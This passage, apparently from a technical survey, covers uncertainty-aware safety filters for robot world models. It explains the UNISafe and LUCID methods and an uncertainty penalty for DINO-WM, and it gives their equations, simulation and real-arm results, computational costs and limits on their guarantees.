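L = L_goal + w · Σ L_rec(ẑᵢ),

where L_goal is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, and L_rec is the autoencoder's error when it reconstructs a predicted state. They tested the method on simulated tasks with loose particles, a rope and a cloth, using deliberately small training sets. They measured the distance between the final and desired arrangement of the material, averaged over five scenes. The table gives the change in this distance compared with DINO-WM without the penalty, so a negative figure is an improvement.

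| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Every positive weight helped with rope and cloth, but the gain for particles was small and depended on the weight. The main comparison with DINO-WM uses the best weight for each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a weight chosen in advance. The results for cloth were also uneven, so five scenes are probably too few for a precise estimate.

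The method assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs states poorly where the world model is unreliable, so it would miss a wrong prediction that looks like a familiar state.

### The UNISafe filter

UNISafe, a safety filter by Seo and colleagues, screens actions proposed by a robot policy or a human operator. It uses uncertainty to determine whether to accept or replace each action.

The training recordings include labels for visible failures, such as a fallen block. From these labels, a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for latent states that show a failure. To cover dangers missing from the recordings, UNISafe adds the uncertainty u of the latest transition to the latent state. An ensemble computes u with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. The combined margin is

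ℓ̃(z, u) = min(ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)),

where ε is a threshold set by conformal prediction and κ is a positive constant. Suppose κ = 1 and ε = 0.5. A fast push has a predicted outcome in which the block is safely on the table, with ℓ = 0.8, but the uncertainty is 0.7. The combined margin is then −0.2, so the filter treats the push as a failure.

A block can also be beyond saving before it falls, for example if it is already sliding off the table. UNISafe therefore computes a safety value V. Leaving out a discount used in training, it is

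V(z̃ₜ) = min{ℓ̃(z̃ₜ), maxₐ V(z̃ₜ₊₁)},

where z̃ is the latent state together with its uncertainty. V is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the safest course has margins of 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, V is −0.1. Adding the margins would give 1.2 and hide the failure.

One network learns to estimate V, and another learns a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest value. For the robot arm, both train on imagined rollouts of up to 30 steps. During the real task, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and applies these rules:

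- If the predicted next state has a value above a small safety margin, the robot carries out the proposed action.
- If the value is too low, the robot carries out the fallback action.
- In an extended version, if the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for human help.

A driving simulation shows why the uncertainty score covers the action as well as the state. The training data left out a dangerous region, and when the imagined car entered that region, the model abruptly moved the car to a safe, familiar place.

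In a related test with 1,000 safe training trajectories, a density score for the latent state alone gave a safety value with a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Scoring the state and action together raised the accuracy to 0.93, and the ensemble reached 0.94.

### UNISafe in simulation and on a real arm

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on the task with three stacked blocks, using a Dreamer policy and 1,000 starting arrangements. They trained it on 3,000 recordings, including failures. The table compares several versions. Unfinished runs reached the time limit without succeeding or failing.

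| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| UNISafe with density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted variance | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

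The Jensen–Rényi version had the highest success rate. The version with total uncertainty left many more runs unfinished. Its failure rate was two percentage points lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, the version with total uncertainty would be preferable only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run.

A safety filter that ignores uncertainty can increase failures. With a different policy, trained to imitate successful demonstrations, the filter for known failures raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 percent. UNISafe lowered the rate to 15 percent but left 28 percent of runs unfinished, compared with 4 percent without a filter.

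Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training set had 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe, against 82 percent with the filter for known failures. All the replayed sequences were dangerous, so the test does not measure how often UNISafe blocks good actions. The blocks were also arranged in nearly the same way every time.

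The halting rule worked in a few examples. The robot continued when the target block had a new colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Seo and colleagues give no rates of missed halts or false alarms for these tests.

### Planning for unfavourable outcomes

UNISafe addresses gaps in the training data, but it evaluates an action by its average outcome. Suppose a block is 5 centimetres from the edge of a table, and a push moves it 2 centimetres 90 percent of the time and 8 centimetres 10 percent of the time. The average distance is 2.6 centimetres, so the push looks safe even though it sometimes sends the block over the edge.

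*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* presents a filter for this problem, called LUCID. It trains against an adversary that can change the predicted distribution of the next state. The value function becomes

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ min_f E_f[V(z′)]},

where the adversary chooses f, the distribution of the next latent state z′. The robot looks for the best action under the worst permitted distribution.

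The adversary's KL divergence from the model's own prediction must not exceed a calibrated limit, and the new states must score below a calibrated threshold on a flow-based novelty measure. If the model gives the block a 10 percent chance of falling, making the fall certain requires a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. The adversary can do this only if the divergence limit is at least 2.3 and the resulting state's novelty score is below the threshold. In training, LUCID also ends an imagined rollout when its novelty score exceeds the threshold.

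In a simulated test, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between runs, and the robot had no measurements of them. The table gives results over 2,000 runs for each of two policies.

| Filter | Dreamer policy, success | Dreamer policy, failure | Diffusion policy, success | Diffusion policy, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
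| None | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Average outcome | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Worst of several samples | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Adversary without familiarity limit | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| LUCID | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

Without the familiarity limit, the adversary could generate impossible accidents, and the robot never completed the task. Random sampling missed many of the rare outcomes that an adversary can search for directly.

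LUCID, used as a safety filter, lowered the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent on a real Franka arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same adversary can also help a robot choose between several proposed actions. In a test of this use, the success rate rose from 35 to 70 percent, but each method had only 20 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

LUCID needs a world model that outputs an explicit distribution, so it does not work directly with DINO-WM or LeWorldModel. It also assumes the model has learned the dangerous outcome. If every recorded block was wooden, the adversary may not reproduce how a steel block would slide. In the robot-arm simulation, LUCID therefore adds UNISafe's ensemble score to discourage unfamiliar actions.

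### The costs of caution

A filter can prevent a failure without helping the robot complete its task. In another LUCID experiment, the robot replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 physical conditions. The filter reduced failures from 47 to 11 percent, but the success rate only rose from 33 to 34 percent. Nearly all the prevented failures became unfinished runs. The filter is therefore useful if a failure would break something, but less useful if the robot could try again.

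Avoiding uncertainty also discourages useful new behaviour. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their penalty favours familiar states over unseen ones. UNISafe treats a high-uncertainty transition as a failure, so it would reject a new grip even if that grip held the block securely.

In the car experiment, driving out of the mapped area was a safe way to avoid the obstacle, but it was also unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to remove the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot usually has no information about which unfamiliar states are safe.

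More varied data can reduce this problem. In the car simulation, Seo and colleagues added random trajectories to 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided danger. Without the random trajectories, the safety value had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 with the uncertainty margin and 0.50 without it. With 1,000 of them, both versions reached 0.97. The margin helped only when the trajectories covered the dangerous states poorly.

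Most of a filter's computation happens during training. UNISafe computes a latent state and its uncertainty in less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. This delay may still matter, because the cameras in the Jenga test produced an image every 0.07 seconds. UNISafe's ensemble uses 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. A planner that penalises uncertainty has more to compute, since it scores every imagined state in its search.

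The fallback policy has a more basic weakness, because it learns from the same world model whose errors the filter is supposed to catch. If the encoder gives steel and wooden blocks the same embedding, the safety value, the fallback action and the halting rule can all be wrong at once. The robot would then replace one bad push with another without halting. An independent check, such as a force sensor with a fixed limit, would not share the encoder's errors. Even a correct decision to halt can be unsafe, for example if the arm is holding a block halfway out of the tower.

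### Guarantees about the model and the world

MOPO's lower bound applies to rewards in the real environment only if the uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the model's true error. A developer cannot verify this condition in regions without data.

UNISafe's calibration guarantees a limit on false alarms for familiar trajectories. In the Jenga task, at least 90 percent of new trajectories should have no more than 10 percent of their transitions above the threshold. A normal game with 200 transitions could therefore contain 20 false alarms and still be within the limit. As with other conformal thresholds, the guarantee does not cover missed dangers or unfamiliar trajectories, which the filter's own actions may produce.

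LUCID's calibration guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the surprise stays below its limit throughout a new trajectory from the same conditions. A separate theorem shows that LUCID's safety value is never too optimistic for any dynamics in the permitted set. The theorem requires an exact solution, which the trained networks only approximate, and the real dynamics must lie in the set. Safety also depends on the classifier, because a block that has fallen behind the tower, out of the camera's view, may still have a positive margin.

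Claims about physical safety therefore need trials on the real robot with the filter running. A developer would need at least 59 independent games without a fall to show with 95 percent confidence that the tower falls in fewer than 5 percent of games. UNISafe's result of 4 falls in 50 replays is consistent with a true fall rate between about 2 and 19 percent. The result applies only to action sequences like those in the test.
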